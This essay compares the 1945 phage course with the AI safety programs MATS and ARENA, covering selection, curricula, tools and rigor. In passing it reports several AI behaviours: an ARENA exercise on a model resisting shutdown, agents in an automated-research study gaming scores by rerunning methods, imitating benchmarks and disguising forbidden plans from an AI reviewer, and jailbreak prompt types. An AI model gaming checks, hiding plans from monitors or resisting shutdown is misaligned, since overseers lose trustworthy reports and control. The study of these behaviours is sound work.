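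The supply of teachers limits admissions more at MATS than it did in the phage course. One instructor and an assistant usually taught the whole phage class, so a few more benches would have allowed a few more students. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and it can't grow much unless it recruits more mentors or asks each of them to supervise more people. Following the example of Cold Spring Harbor's auditors, MATS could reach some of the people it turns away more cheaply by letting them attend the seminars without a project or a stipend. They would miss the project, which takes up most of a fellow's time.

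An admission rate of 5.7 percent shows that many people want the places, but a program this selective can still pick the wrong people. Completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026.

### How well applications predict performance

MATS's mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) measures how well application data predict the average of these ratings, which is a rough guide to quality. It reports the share of variance explained, which would be 100 percent if the data predicted every fellow's score exactly and zero if they did no better than giving every fellow the mean score.

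The result was 8 percent for the 57 fellows in the seventh cohort, 34 percent for the 67 in the eighth and 26 percent for the 55 in the ninth. The unnamed author summarizes these figures as less than 25 percent, which is true only of the seventh cohort.

Even these figures are probably too high, because a regression fits some chance patterns, and fits more when it has more measures and fewer people. The analysis of the eighth and ninth cohorts used at least seven measures, because MATS had begun to collect reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. Seven measures unrelated to performance would, on average, appear to explain about 11 percent of the variance among 67 people and 13 percent among 55. Three such measures, the fewest the analysis can have used for the seventh cohort, would appear to explain about 5 percent, so the 8 percent for that cohort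 is little evidence that the measures predict performance.

In three cohorts, scores on a coding test from the company CodeSignal predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen applicant who was admitted outscored a randomly chosen one who wasn't about 70 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But among the fellows, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. The author recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

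That may be good advice, but the missing correlation doesn't establish it, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. Suppose that test scores and research performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and that MATS admits the top 5.7 percent by test score alone. The fellows' scores are then all high and differ too little to explain much of the difference in their performance. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the correlation among the fellows drops to about 0.21, and the share of variance in performance explained by test scores drops from 25 percent to less than 5. With 60 fellows, a correlation that small would be hard to distinguish from none.

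MATS considers much more than the test, which distorts the comparison further. To get in, an applicant with a poor score has to be more impressive in other ways, such as having written a strong paper, than an applicant with an excellent score. Low scorers among the fellows therefore tend to have other strengths, so high scorers may do no better than them, or even do worse, even if the test is useful.

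To find out, MATS would need to admit some people whose test scores hadn't influenced the decision. It could fill ten places per cohort by lottery from applicants above a minimum standard, without telling mentors which fellows these were, and compare the ratings after several cohorts. The lottery would have to include people with low test scores. Mentors might reasonably object to supervising someone they hadn't chosen, so the lottery would probably have to be limited to people each stream was willing to take, which would make it less informative.

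The composite score is somewhat useful as a minimum standard. Among the people who advanced to choose streams, the streams almost never ranked anyone in the lowest deciles by composite score. MATS's author proposes a firm cutoff around the 30th or 40th percentile of that group, and thinks application data is little help in distinguishing people near the top. The cutoff seems sensible for saving reviewers' time. The streams' rankings are weaker evidence about research ability, since they show whom the streams want and not how those people later perform.

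Changes in the selection process haven't had an obvious effect on the ratings either. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, although MATS had partly centralized its review by the ninth. Perhaps the old and new methods choose equally well. Or mentors may judge fellows against others they have supervised, which would keep the average about the same even if the fellows improved.

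### Established scientists and beginners

The phage course admitted more established scientists than people usually expect of a training program. MATS's applicants are probably earlier in their careers, though the published figures allow only a rough comparison. For the ninth MATS cohort, 28 percent of applicants had doctoral-level education, 36 percent had a master's and 35 percent a bachelor's. Among phage students up to 1949, 57 percent were researchers with doctorates. MATS reports a doctoral share of 8 percent for summer 2026, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75 percent, so the apparent drop may be an error. The MATS figures describe applicants, and the people it admits may have more or less formal education.

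An established scientist could take the methods back to their own laboratory and put other people to work on them. Mudd came from the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. Two people from the university took the course in each of the next three years, two more in 1950, and another two in 1952. Eleven students from one university in eight years suggests that colleagues there helped recruit them, though the lists don't record who sent them and some may have heard of the course elsewhere.

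Established scientists also brought skills that the phage group lacked. Szilard took the course with Aaron Novick of the Argonne National Laboratory, and the two stayed on that summer to try crossing phages T2 and T4. Their first results were inconclusive. By 1950, Novick could show other phage researchers the chemostat, a device he and Szilard had designed to keep bacteria growing at a steady rate indefinitely. Someone who had learned biology only from Delbrück would have been less likely to build it. The two had already used it for preliminary measurements of mutation rates.

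Mark Adams was an associate professor when he took the phage course in 1946. He taught it with Delbrück in 1947, then took over and taught it every year but one through 1953. An organizer who admits only beginners will usually wait longer before a former participant can take charge.

Beginners have more of their careers left and can more easily give up everything else for twelve weeks, but they often need the program to lead to a job. A professor who spent three weeks on phages and found nothing interesting could return to the old subject without much harm. A fellow with no job to return to needs a finished project and a good reference, and so has a reason to choose a question that is certain to produce a result. If Wentworth is right that selection favors people who work on easy problems, this pressure will strengthen that bias. It will also make fellows less willing to tell their mentors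 that a project isn't worth continuing.

MATS's application process gives some advantage to people who are already close to the field. Applicants whose research is distant from it have their research score cut by 40 percent. Of all the types of reference, one from an AI safety organization best predicted whether a stream would want the applicant. Both may be reasonable ways to find people who can finish a project in twelve weeks, since someone who knows the software and the literature will start faster. But both would have counted against Szilard, because his best work was in another field and his referees would have been physicists.

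An organizer who wants professors to attend could offer them separate places. A session of two or three weeks, with set exercises and a test of the necessary mathematics and programming, would suit a professor who can't move to Berkeley for a whole season. The organizer could also invite each professor to bring a graduate student or technician who could carry on the work back home.

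## Teaching a shared set of techniques

Students in the first phage course had nine half-days at the bench. Delbrück planned the experiments so that later ones used the skills, and sometimes the cultures, from earlier ones.

### The nine laboratory periods

The outline that the Long Island Biological Association mailed to applicants lists the experiments for every period.

| Period | What students did | What they learned from it |
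|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grew and counted a phage stock, picked out resistant bacteria, isolated a new phage | How to make, measure and find phages |
| 2 | Watched bacteria burst under a microscope, moved the resistant bacteria to fresh plates | What happens to single cells when a culture clears |
| 3 | Inactivated phages with blood serum, moved the resistant bacteria again | How to classify phages and measure a rate |
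| 4 | Tested the resistant bacteria against several phages | Which phages attack in similar ways, and how far a count depends on the host |
| 5 | Ran a trial one-step growth experiment | How to time a phage's growth and estimate its yield |
| 6 | Put serum on infected bacteria, plated phages on two mixed strains | How serum affects a phage that has already attached, and how to tell phages apart |
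| 7 | Repeated the growth experiment precisely | How to get a figure worth comparing with other people's |
| 8 | Repeated it with several phages per bacterium | Whether extra phages change the result |
| 9 | Infected bacteria with two kinds of phage | How one kind can exclude the other |

To make a stock of phage, students added a little to a growing culture of bacteria. The cloudy liquid clears as the cells burst, then clouds over again later because a few resistant mutants have survived and multiplied. Students also collected these mutants by spreading bacteria on a dish with so much phage that only resistant cells could form colonies. They moved each mutant to fresh plates twice, which helps remove phages carried over with it. By the fourth period they had purified strains to test. If one mutation protects a bacterium from two phages, those phages probably attack it in a similar way.

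The mixed strains in the sixth period worked on the same principle. Suppose one strain resists phage X and the other resists phage Y. Either phage alone kills only one strain in the bacterial film and leaves a cloudy plaque. If an infected cell releases both phages, they kill both strains around it and leave a clear plaque. Someone who infects bacteria with both phages, as the students did in the ninth period, can look for clear plaques to see whether any cell produced both.

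### Counting phages and timing their growth

Plaque counting was more than twenty years old by 1945. Félix d'Hérelle, one of the discoverers of phages, had claimed that the number of plaques measures the number of phages. According to *From plaques to pocks*, a history of how the method spread to animal viruses, the Australian biologist Macfarlane Burnet confirmed the theory behind that claim and improved the sampling. The claim is easy to test by dilution because, if each plaque comes from one phage, a tenfold dilution should give a tenth as many plaques.

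The growth experiment combines plaque counts with the exponential calculation that students needed to infect bacteria with one phage each. In its general form, the Poisson formula, the fraction of bacteria that receive exactly *k* phages from an average of *m* is:

*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ / *k*!

Phage researchers call *m* the multiplicity of infection. The numbers in the following example are invented and round.

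1. **Count the stock.** A student dilutes the stock a millionfold, plates 0.1 ml and counts 150 plaques. The stock contains 150 ÷ (0.1 × 10⁻⁶), or 1.5 billion, phages per milliliter.
2. **Infect the bacteria.** The student dilutes the stock fifteenfold, to 100 million phages per milliliter, and adds 1 ml of it to 10 ml of culture with 100 million bacteria per milliliter. The multiplicity is 0.1, so about 9.5 percent of the bacteria catch a phage, and 95 percent of those catch only one.
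3. **Dilute the mixture.** A few minutes later the student dilutes everything ten-thousandfold. Any phages that the cells release will now be too far from other bacteria to infect them, so growth stops after one round. This is why the experiment has "one-step" in its name.
4. **Plate samples at intervals.** At first each infected cell lands on the dish whole, bursts there and makes a single plaque. These early plates show 80 plaques, so 0.1 ml of the mixture holds about 80 infected cells. The formula predicts about 86, which is well within chance variation.
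5. **Wait for the burst.** After the latent period, the time between infection and the first bursts, the count climbs. It levels off at 8,000 plaques for the same dilution. Nobody can count that many on one dish, so the student dilutes another hundredfold, counts 80 and multiplies.
6. **Divide.** 8,000 ÷ 80 gives a yield of 100 phages per infected cell.

Errors in the two counts carry over into the yield. A count of 80 typically varies by about 9 from chance alone, so a yield from one plate at each stage has an uncertainty of about 16 percent. Using four plates at each stage reduces that to 8 percent.

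Phages that never attached to a cell cause a different error because they also make plaques on the early plates. If 20 of the 80 early plaques came from free phages, there were only 60 infected cells, and the yield was about 133. Serum can remove most of these free phages if it spares the infected cells. That is probably why Delbrück put the experiment with serum and infected bacteria between the trial run and the precise one.

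Some phages also fail to make plaques. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Early Days at Caltech* (1993), Delbrück used Poisson's statistics to find the proportion that succeed, which phage researchers call the efficiency of plating. For example, suppose he divides a very dilute sample among 100 tubes of bacteria, and a tube clears if it receives at least one working phage. If 37 tubes stay cloudy, then e⁻ᵐ is 0.37, so m, the average number of working phages per tube, is about 1. If the same volume of sample makes only half a plaque on average when he plates it, the efficiency is 50 percent.

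### Reading and repeating other people's work

These measurements took up much of the phage literature. August Doermann, one of the two course assistants, spent the summer of 1945 studying an odd effect in which a few phages destroyed bacteria within 21 to 25 minutes but a larger number took almost eight hours. A student who had finished the eighth period knew how to set both ratios of phages to bacteria and follow the bursts, so could have repeated Doermann's comparison unaided.

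A course graduate could also have followed much of the more ambitious work. In 1948 Luria and Renato Dulbecco crossed phages that they had damaged with ultraviolet light, and James Watson, then a graduate student, studied phages damaged by X-rays. According to the Long Island Biological Association, Watson concluded that these phages were much less likely to recover than those damaged by ultraviolet light. The course graduate might have needed help with the radiation equipment, but would have understood how to count the survivors and work out how many cells had received more than one phage.

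A graduate of the 1945 course could read and repeat almost any paper whose results came from counting phages, which in the 1940s included most of the phage group's genetics. But nothing in the syllabus would have prepared a student to repeat chemical work like Seymour Cohen's. He was at Cold Spring Harbor that summer, separating sugar phosphates on paper and comparing the growth of phages with the production of DNA.

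The techniques are still in use. *Defeating Antibiotic- and Phage-Resistant Enterococcus faecalis Using a Phage Cocktail* (2018) bases its growth experiment on the method that Ellis and Delbrück published in 1939. The experiment used one phage per hundred bacteria, a ten-thousandfold dilution and plaque counts over two hours, all steps that a member of the 1945 class could follow.

That student could also criticize recent experiments. *Quantitative phage-host interaction profiling* used a multiplicity of 0.1 and estimated the number of infected cells from the number of phages added. This overestimates the infected cells by only about 5 percent, which hardly matters, because few cells are infected by more than one phage. *Characteristics of Environmental Klebsiella pneumoniae and Klebsiella oxytoca Bacteriophages* used a multiplicity of 1. If all the phages attached, about 42 percent of the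 infected cells had two or more, so counting one infected cell per phage would greatly overestimate the number of infected cells.

Gunther Stent, who took the course in 1948, later gave the plaque assay more credit than "any other single factor" for the growth of phage research, as *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes him. But Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had the assay in the 1930s, and their work didn't produce a community. Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet soon changed fields, and the National Academy of Sciences memoir notes that neither left disciples. Delbrück had students, as well as a better growth experiment than theirs.

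### The laboratory manuals

A course for 15 people a year can't train someone from every laboratory that wants a technique. Maloy credits the courses' manuals with spreading their methods. The manuals contained detailed protocols and were updated as the methods changed. Mark Adams, who taught the phage course for most of its early years, wrote *Bacteriophages* (1959), a textbook with a long section on laboratory methods. Jeffrey Miller's *Experiments in Molecular Genetics* (1972) grew out of the first bacterial genetics course.

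A manual's details matter because small omissions can ruin an experiment. In 1948 Adams found that phage T5 needs calcium to survive as well as to multiply. Someone who left out the calcium would get low counts and might blame the phage or the host. A protocol can convey such a requirement in one line, but it is less useful for teaching judgment, such as how to decide whether a faint spot on a crowded dish is a plaque. Students learn that faster by working beside someone who has seen thousands of plaques.

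### ARENA's curriculum

The latest published evaluation of ARENA, the London bootcamp, covers the session from May 25 to June 26, 2026, which 26 people completed. ARENA asked them to rate their confidence in each subject out of 10 before and after the program, and to estimate how long they would have needed to learn the material alone.

| Week | Main exercises | Confidence before and after | Estimated time alone |
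|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (optional) | Building and training neural networks in PyTorch, the standard software library | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | Building a transformer, then locating the parts of one that produce a behavior | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Training systems by reward, including rewards learned from human ratings | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
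| Evaluations | Designing tests of models, building AI agents, limiting what an untrusted model can do | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| Capstone | A short project of the participant's own, and career advice | | |

ARENA participants work in pairs, with lectures in the morning and teaching assistants on call. The online curriculum covers more than the program does. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) counted 33 sets of exercises in five chapters, 12 of them on interpretability.

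The newest chapter, on what ARENA calls alignment science, has five exercise sets that take a day or two each. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote the chapter and announced it in February 2026 in *New ARENA material*. In one set, participants study experiments in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off before it finished its tasks. They change features of the setup to find out whether the model was resisting shutdown or had misunderstood the situation.

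Many of the exercises are guided replications. The course writer first reproduces a published result and then breaks the work into steps, according to *How ARENA course material gets made*. One example uses *The Geometry of Truth*, a paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Participants give a model true and false statements and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. They then fit a linear probe, which combines those numbers into a score:

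score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Each *x* is an activation, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that true statements score high and false ones low. Testing the probe on statements about a subject left out of the fitting shows whether it picks up something general about truth or only a pattern in the original statements. As in the phage course, the instructor knows what result to expect.

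The confidence ratings suggest that people learn a lot at ARENA, but the ratings are weak evidence of skill. ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been, and a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which would make the gains look larger than they were. Participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the material without ARENA add up to 9.6 weeks for four weeks of teaching, but these are guesses from people who had mostly enjoyed the course. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, which a comparison of learning speeds doesn't measure.

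Final ratings for the previous session, in January and February, were higher in all four subjects. ARENA reported 7.0 for interpretability and reinforcement learning and 7.9 for evaluations. But that class also started with higher ratings in most subjects, and the later one included more doctoral researchers from other fields. Without a common test, nobody can tell whether the teaching changed or only the participants did. To measure what the phage course was trying to teach, ARENA could give each class a short paper it hadn't seen and record how many pairs reproduced the main number in a day.

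The criticisms are probably more useful than the averages. Several participants thought they and others had got through only about half of the interpretability material. In the evaluations week, some wanted clearer guidance on what makes a test strong, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance.

ARENA is also small compared with the programs its graduates go on to join. In 2026, 55 people finished its first two sessions, while MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort. Even if all 55 had joined the same MATS cohort, they would have made up less than half of it. The free curriculum reaches more people, but nobody knows how many finish it. Kaieda found that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had copied it 777 times by August 2026, though some of them may not have started the exercises.

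Kaieda's difficulties were as basic as the arithmetic in Delbrück's admission test. Kaieda could manage the mathematics but kept losing track of the shapes of arrays, the grids of numbers that hold a model's activations.

### The software researchers share

Interpretability researchers need to see and change what happens inside a model. ARENA teaches TransformerLens, a library that records the activations at each stage of a transformer and lets the user alter them. It also teaches tools for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the many features that a network represents with the same numbers. A newer library, circuit-tracer, helps users build attribution graphs, which map how internal features influence one another and the model's answer. Participants build a graph from scratch before using the library, so they know what the software is doing.

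For evaluations, participants use Inspect, a library from the UK AI Security Institute that runs a set of tasks on a model and scores the results. They also build a small version of Petri and then use the full tool, in which one AI system holds long conversations with another to try to bring out bad behavior.

Some of what the fellowships teach is also used in research. Anthropic researchers used Petri in a large study of automated alignment research in 2026, and a participant in that summer's ARENA class could have understood how they got their scores. But we lack a count of how many fellows use each tool. A curriculum only shows what its writers consider worth learning, and a team inside an AI company may work mostly with private software.

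This toolkit also goes out of date much faster than the phage group's. ARENA warns that leading techniques can become obsolete within months. Even a method that still works may depend on an old version of a library. Kaieda had trouble installing a package for one exercise, although it was on the official list. ARENA tests and updates its exercises, which serves some of the same purpose as the Cold Spring Harbor manuals, but it has to do this far more often.

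### What MATS teaches everyone

All MATS fellows get supervision and an audience for their work, but they don't all get technical lessons. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also meet a research manager weekly. MATS also runs workshops on parts of the research process and seminars on safety and governance. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program and present their work at a symposium at the end.

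These requirements teach fellows to define a question, explain a plan and present results, but they don't ensure that two fellows can use the same software. MATS (2026) warns that its program is a poor fit for people who mainly want structured coursework.

Fellows in some streams have more common ground. According to MATS, the Anthropic mentors in the autumn 2026 program shared an application, supervised projects together and generally used the same infrastructure. Their fellows could probably run one another's experiments with little trouble. A fellow working on the mathematics of agency would have no reason to learn that infrastructure.

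MATS fellows used to take a common course, Alignment 201, before their projects. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the organizers replaced it because of time constraints and feedback from fellows. Most of that winter's fellows had strategy discussions instead. Neel Nanda's stream had the most thorough technical training, a month-long remote curriculum that ended in a research sprint. Nanda also used the curriculum to select fellows, admitting 10 of the 30 people who started it.

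Fellows that winter rated their gains at 1.53 points out of 10 for technical depth and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. ARENA's reported gains were larger, at two to four points, but its survey asked different questions. Someone who spends two months on one hard experiment may also learn things that a rating of "technical skills" barely reflects.

### What to teach when agents do much of the work

Students in the phage course in 1945 had to pour plates and count plaques by hand, while an alignment researcher can now ask an AI agent to write the code, run the experiment and draft the analysis. Lessons on working with coding agents were among the most common requests for new material from ARENA's latest class.

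In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much alignment research can be done by AI agents. Chen Yueh-Han did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, and it provides some of the best evidence on what fellowships should teach. The study covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

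For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, wrote a short description of each one and tried it on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could see each other's results and reuse each other's code. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI system checked their code for violations of either rule.

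The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. On a benchmark where a perfect model scores 1:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the fractions. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give a score of 0.43, but if the last is zero, the score is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

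The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri conversations. But they did not fully fix the failures. In one set of sycophancy runs, for example, the agents closed less than 30 percent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher at $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for a full eight hours.

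Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents submitted roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overestimates the winner's performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Testing the winner on new data removes this bias, which is one reason the unseen benchmark and the Petri results are more convincing than the leaderboard.

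In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups of runs reached similar scores. So for problems with good benchmarks, a fellow who has learned to suggest plausible training methods may not add much to what agents can already do.

The agents' mistakes better show what people still need to know. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer would not recognize it. Someone who had never learned how scores vary by chance might accept a lucky rerun as a discovery.

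These problems had benchmarks to catch errors, but much of alignment doesn't. In Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), the main worry is research that looks convincing but contains systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even without sabotage by the agents. Developers would then trust a system they had failed to align.

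McDougall used to advise ARENA participants to write their code without AI assistance. In *New ARENA material*, he leans toward letting them work faster with AI and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He thinks the course is still useful partly because it teaches skepticism. In one exercise, participants have to work out why an attempt to steer a model's behavior through its activations failed.

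This change is sensible if people still do each basic measurement by hand at least once. A researcher who has fitted a probe and watched it fail on a new subject has some idea what to ask when an agent reports a success. After that, coding a tenth probe by hand is probably a poor use of a short program. A course could use the time saved to teach participants to check agents' work. For example, they could examine ten agent-written results, three of which contain a lucky rerun, leaked test data or a wrongly described method, while the instructor records how many of the three they catch.

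### How much of a toolkit exists

Fellows who run experiments on models share a set of software tools. PyTorch, TransformerLens and Inspect are freely available, ARENA teaches all three, and someone who knows them can soon start reading another group's code. Not all MATS fellows use these tools, because some work, such as analyzing legislation, doesn't require them.

Statistical practice is less uniform. Machine learning supplies the basic methods, but some people who had just spent a week building evaluations asked for more help with baselines and significance. In the phage course, students had to think about chance to calculate a yield, because the statistics were part of the experiment, whereas an evaluation library will produce a score even if the user doesn't know how much it would change on a second run.

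The concepts are the least settled part. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. This definition is clear enough to study, but applying it depends on finding out what the model knows. They also found that results from agents optimizing a single benchmark didn't generalize. Two benchmarks with the same name may therefore measure different things, whereas two people counting plaques from a T4 stock on strain B were measuring the same thing.

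They therefore used several benchmarks at once. The jailbreak set, for example, includes prompts that end in a strange string of text, prompts that ask the model to play a role, and reworded harmful requests. Fellows in related streams could adopt an entire set like this, much as phage researchers adopted the same seven phages. They would have to revise it regularly, because a benchmark that is difficult for this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

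## Holding everyone to one standard of rigor

In the first phage course, students were to spend as many half-days discussing their results as they spent at the bench. Later annual reports don't mention an even split, so it may have lasted only one summer.

### Comparing results in class

Since all the students did the same experiments, they could compare their results. Suppose six students plate the same dilution of the same phage stock and count 76, 84, 91, 79, 88 and 130 plaques. The first five counts average about 84, and a count of that size typically varies by about 9 by chance, so chance can explain the differences among them. The sixth count is about 46 above that average, or five times the typical variation. That student probably made a mistake in diluting and has to find it. After a few such cases, a class agrees on when a discrepancy matters.

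These counts are invented, because the Long Island Biological Association published the plan for the discussions but no account of them. But the question must have come up often, since nearly every experiment in the plan ended in a count, a rate or a ratio. In 1946 students worked in pairs, so each also had a partner to question their numbers.

Students also gave talks, nine of the 23 listed for 1949, 1950 and 1951. In 1949, Charles Ehret spoke on the genetics of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond animal. The next year Robert Loevinger, a hospital physicist, explained ionizing radiation, and Guy Barry, an organic chemist, explained a way of separating chemicals. In 1951, the student speakers covered bacterial transformation and the mathematics of bacterial mutation (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1951). Speakers like these have to justify their methods to people with different training, who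 may question what specialists take for granted. But the lists give only names and titles, so they don't show how hard the audience questioned the speakers.

According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the organizers of the sister course in bacterial genetics wanted the class of 1950 to "analyze critically some of the recent work" in the field. This is the clearest statement that students should learn to criticize research. The descriptions of the phage course mention only techniques, theories and current research.

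Reports of the annual phage meetings are better evidence of what researchers expected from each other. About 35 people attended the August 1950 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor. Luria had compared plaque counts of purified phage samples with counts of the particles visible in an electron microscope, and the two counts always agreed within a factor of two. Everyone at the meeting relied on plaque counts, and Luria had checked them with a method that has different sources of error. At the 1951 meeting, Lloyd Kozloff reported that some material from a parent phage ends up in its offspring, and that James Watson and Ole Maaløe had found the same thing.

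The 1950 meeting ended with beer, pizza and a mock trial of Delbrück for spitting into his cultures. Loevinger, who had taken the phage course that summer, was the judge, and the jury found Delbrück guilty. People seldom joke like this about a leader whose work they are afraid to criticize.

### Delbrück's disbelief

Stories about the phage group's severity come mostly from memoirs. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993) reports that Delbrück's response to a new result, "I don't believe a word of it", became famous among his colleagues. He was also known to tell speakers that theirs was the worst seminar he had ever heard. Seymour Benzer remembered that Delbrück took people who had put off writing up their experiments to a marine station for three days, where they "mercilessly criticized each other's drafts" and each finished a paper. *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016), on the blog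 Why Evolution Is True, describes pedantic and even aggressive questioning as normal around him.

None of these stories takes place in the phage course. Delbrück was its main instructor for only the first three years, so most students learned from Mark Adams or a later teacher. If they met Delbrück at all, it was as a visiting lecturer.

The people who told these stories had also mostly stayed in the field. *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (Cairns, Stent and Watson, 1966) collected essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday from biologists whose careers he had influenced. Its editors wanted to preserve the group's "folklore" as well as its history. Someone who gave up phage research after a humiliating seminar would probably not have been asked to contribute.

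Open disbelief isn't a standard by itself, since anyone can disbelieve anything. Delbrück was often wrong. When Benzer presented a mutation that changed a fruit fly's body clock, Delbrück walked out of the lecture, and Benzer turned out to be right. Hayes adds that Delbrück was always the first to admit such mistakes. If so, a young researcher with a good experiment could change his mind, and his skepticism gave people a reason to do better experiments.

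Hayes quotes Gunther Stent as saying that the group brought "previously unknown standards of experimental design, deductive logic, and data evaluation" to microbial genetics, and so settled disputes that had lasted ten years or more. Stent belonged to the group and admired it, but the 1943 experiment on resistant bacteria fits his description well.

The same people were slow to accept good evidence of a kind they didn't use. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues in New York published chemical evidence that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one bacterium to another. Delbrück and Luria knew and admired Avery's work but did not conclude that genes are made of DNA. In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labeled the DNA and the protein of phages with different radioactive elements and found that the DNA entered the bacteria while most of the protein stayed outside. Their experiment persuaded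 the group, though Hayes considers it less rigorous than Avery's.

Hayes gives several reasons for the delay. Avery's effect was known in only one species, biologists thought DNA was too simple to carry much information, and traces of protein might have contaminated the samples. He gives most weight to the evidence being biochemical. Luria later said that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", perhaps unconsciously. Their shared standard helped them judge phage experiments but may have made them worse at judging Avery's work.

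### How fellowships check a project

Fellows cannot check their results against the rest of the class, as phage students could with plaque counts, because nobody else is doing their experiment. The mentor does most of the checking, since they see the work every week and know the subject. But the mentor often chose the question and may be a coauthor of the paper, so they share some of the fellow's reasons for wanting a positive result. The research manager is less involved and can notice that a project is drifting, but may not know enough about the subject to spot a bad control.

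MATS also has reviewers score the mid-program research plan, and fellows present to a wider audience at the final symposium. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors (MATS, 2025). Ten teams gave talks, and everyone contributed to a poster session. A poster can draw sharp questions, but whether it does depends on who stops to read it.

Some fellows submit papers to machine-learning conferences, whose reviewers have no stake in the program. Conference review is the most independent of these checks, but the reviews often arrive after the cohort has gone home, when fellows can no longer easily rerun an experiment. Phage students could repeat a doubtful measurement at the next laboratory session.

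### What mentors' ratings measure

MATS found that the four ratings mentors give each fellow mostly rise and fall together. Two of the four are for research execution and knowledge of AI safety, and a fellow can run careful experiments while knowing little about the field. If mentors shared a detailed standard, one might therefore expect the ratings to diverge fairly often.

The analysis used principal components, a method that looks for the one weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation among fellows. With four unrelated ratings, the best combination would capture about a quarter. In MATS's data it captured 60 to 70 percent. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation *r*, then:

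share captured = (1 + 3*r*) / 4

Shares of 60 and 70 percent therefore correspond to correlations of about 0.47 and 0.60.

An unnamed MATS analyst calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor forms one general impression and lets it influence every answer. That is probably part of the explanation. But good researchers may also be good at several things, and a generous mentor who raises everyone's scores on every question would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, MATS could ask a second person to rate only research execution, based on the written work, without seeing the mentor's scores.

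The ratings average 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, with about a quarter to a third of fellows counting as high quality. Similar averages don't show that mentors agree. Suppose one mentor gives a fellow 9, another gives a different fellow 5.5, and each would have given the other's fellow the same score. The mentors disagree about both fellows, but the average is 7.25 whichever fellow each of them rates.

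The research plan comes closest to double marking, because its reviewers and the mentor judge the same fellow. Their scores are only weakly correlated, and the correlation has fallen from cohort to cohort. A plan written halfway through may be a poor guide to the finished project, or reviewers and mentors may be looking for different things.

Groups of streams also value different skills when they choose applicants. The groups that test models' capabilities weight most skills about equally, but they are slightly less likely to pick someone with high marks for soft skills when other scores are equal. These differences are weak evidence about rigor, because teams need different skills for different work. A team building monitoring software needs more programmers than a team studying a network's geometry, but both might still make the same objections to a bad experiment.

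For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS tried to measure judgment directly. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants evaluate an imaginary line of research. A scoring key is used to give them one of four grades, from "exceeds expectations" down to "below", and a fifth label marks people who misused AI tools. Each stream could decide whether to require the test, and not all did, so about 394 of some 600 applicants at that stage took it.

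### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, offers a more direct test. It studies whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. The project needed experts' judgments to use as the right answers, and these were hard to get.

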